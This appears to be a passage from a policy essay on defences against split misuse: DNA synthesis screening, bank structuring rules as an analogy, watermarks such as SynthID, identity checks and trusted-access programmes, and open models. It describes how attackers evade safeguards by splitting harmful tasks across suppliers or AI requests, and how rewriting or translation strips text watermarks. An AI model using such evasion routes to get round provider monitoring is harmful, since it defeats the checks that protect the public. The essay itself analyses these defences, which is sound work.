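IFP argues that DNA screening can substantially reduce risk once about 80 per cent of suppliers do it, if attackers cannot tell which ones. It compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. In IFP's model, raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 per cent.

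Splitting an order could make detection more likely. If 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and a customer picks one at random, the order has a 20 per cent chance of going unscreened. If the customer splits it among five, the chance that none of them screens is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. This helps only if a supplier can recognise its piece as dangerous. If every piece looks harmless, splitting the order still favours the attacker, because no supplier sees the whole.

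The comparison with LoJack is also imperfect, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas someone assembling a dangerous sequence has to succeed only once. IFP warns that a public list of suppliers that screen would show attackers which ones to avoid. The new policy makes it harder to keep such a list private, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified.

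Records of DNA orders could help when each piece ordered looks harmless. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), which helped to organise it. The letter calls for mandatory screening and also for mandatory records, partly because people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know their orders can be traced. But one supplier's records do not reveal an order split among several suppliers until an investigator compares them with the others' records.

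Screening seems to cost little. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted customer checks were at least as accurate as checks by a person and cost $1.18 each instead of $14.04. It also cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, though such estimates depend heavily on guesses about how likely a pandemic is.

Coverage is a bigger problem because the US policy does not apply to privately funded buyers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could still spread through trade, since foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool for this reason.

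### How banks add up split deposits

Banking law deals with splitting more directly. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that several deposits on the same day are for the same person, it must add them together, so deposits of $6,000 and $5,000 require a report. Splitting a sum to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even if the money came from a legal source.

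The rule works partly because banks verify their customers and partly because amounts of money are easy to add. Requests to an AI model have no common unit, so a provider cannot add a chemistry question to a programming question and compare the total with a threshold. It has to judge what the two would accomplish together. DNA orders are an intermediate case. Software can test whether fragments overlap or belong to the same known sequence, but someone has to bring the orders together first.

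A bank, like an AI provider, doesn't see what its customers do at competitors. But it can report to a government agency that receives reports from every bank, and the ban on structuring (splitting deposits to avoid reporting requirements) applies to the customer wherever the deposits are made. AI providers could similarly forbid customers to split a harmful task. This would give them clear grounds to close an account, but it would not help them detect the splitting.

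A rule against splitting can also hurt innocent people, as the structuring law has. A shop may deposit $9,000 at a time because it takes in that much each week, or because its insurance covers no more cash than that. US tax investigators seized money from many small businesses because of such patterns. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these cases and found that about nine in ten involved money from legal sources. Congress restricted the seizures in 2019. An AI provider that notices a suspicious pattern would do better to ask the customer about it before closing the account.

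### Marks that survive editing

Provenance marks identify AI-generated media after it leaves the provider. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID into video from Veo. If someone joins 150 Veo clips into a fake documentary, each clip keeps its watermark, so a detector can find the mark in the finished film even though Google never saw it. If the film also includes real footage, the detector may be able to tell which parts are AI-generated.

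The SynthID watermark is designed to survive common changes such as compression and cropping, but heavier alterations can weaken it, and a very short clip gives the detector less data. Content Credentials is a signed record attached to a file. Editing software that supports Content Credentials can list every source clip in the joined film's record. The record is easier to lose than a watermark because many websites remove it when a user uploads the file, and a screenshot never contains it.

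Text can also carry a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice. Pasting several answers together preserves most of the pattern, but thorough rewriting or translation can destroy it. A reader can use a fact learned from the text without reproducing the watermark, so provenance marks don't protect against harms that depend on knowledge.

A mark also helps only if somebody checks for it. The New Hampshire voters who received the fake Biden call had no practical way to test it for a watermark. Marks are more useful to investigators and to websites that scan uploads, but even these checkers cannot treat an unmarked video as genuine, because it may come from a model that adds no mark.

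### Privacy and excluded users

Privacy is the strongest objection to identity checks. A verified account connects a person's name to everything they ask, which may include questions about their health or a government they fear. Hashing an email address hides it from casual view, but the hash is still meant to let OpenAI link one person's requests. A provider could limit the privacy loss by requiring strict checks only for its riskiest services, but this works less well against split tasks, because their pieces are spread across the ordinary service.

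Monitoring that compares requests over time is especially difficult when the provider does not retain a customer's data. OpenAI treats trusted access and zero data retention as separate approvals. According to OpenAI, a project with zero data retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber, the company's most restricted security model. This is a reasonable compromise for a specialised model with few customers, but imposing similar conditions on ordinary models would undermine the confidentiality that zero-retention customers chose.

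The main problem with trusted access and withheld models is that they exclude legitimate researchers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some of these researchers, but the programme accepts only selected institutions. Individuals cannot normally apply for Daybreak Red, and Daybreak is not available in every region. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check. The company also removed some verified users' access because of its own technical error and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

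Defenders of trusted access can answer that without it, providers would often refuse everyone. Daybreak Blue lets approved security researchers do more than the standard service allows, and those who are turned down keep the access they already had. This argument fails if a provider makes its standard service stricter because trusted access exists, and that change is what would make verification effective against split tasks. An independent appeal process and free verification for students would reduce the unfairness.

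### Models that no provider controls

Open models weaken every measure that depends on a provider. Someone who runs one on their own computer needs no account, so identity checks and account fees don't apply. Open models weaken withholding the most, because one company gains little by keeping back an ability that a free model already has. They also seriously weaken provenance marks, since a person who controls the software can choose not to add them.

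The usual reply is that restrictions on stronger models still matter as long as those models add something. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that this has to be judged separately for each kind of harm. It cites an early 2024 analysis that found open models added little risk in the automated discovery of security flaws but substantial risk in the creation of nonconsensual sexual images. Models have improved so much since then that the finding about security flaws may no longer hold. The essay also proposes requiring anyone who hosts an open or closed model for others to monitor and report misuse. This rule would cover companies that rent out open models, but not people who run them at home.

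Open models do much less to undermine checks outside the model, because a DNA supplier can refuse an order, and a database can reject an unauthorised change, whichever model the attacker used. But many harms never pass through a suitable checkpoint. Someone can harass a neighbour with forged messages using only a phone, whereas making a pathogen requires materials that few companies sell.
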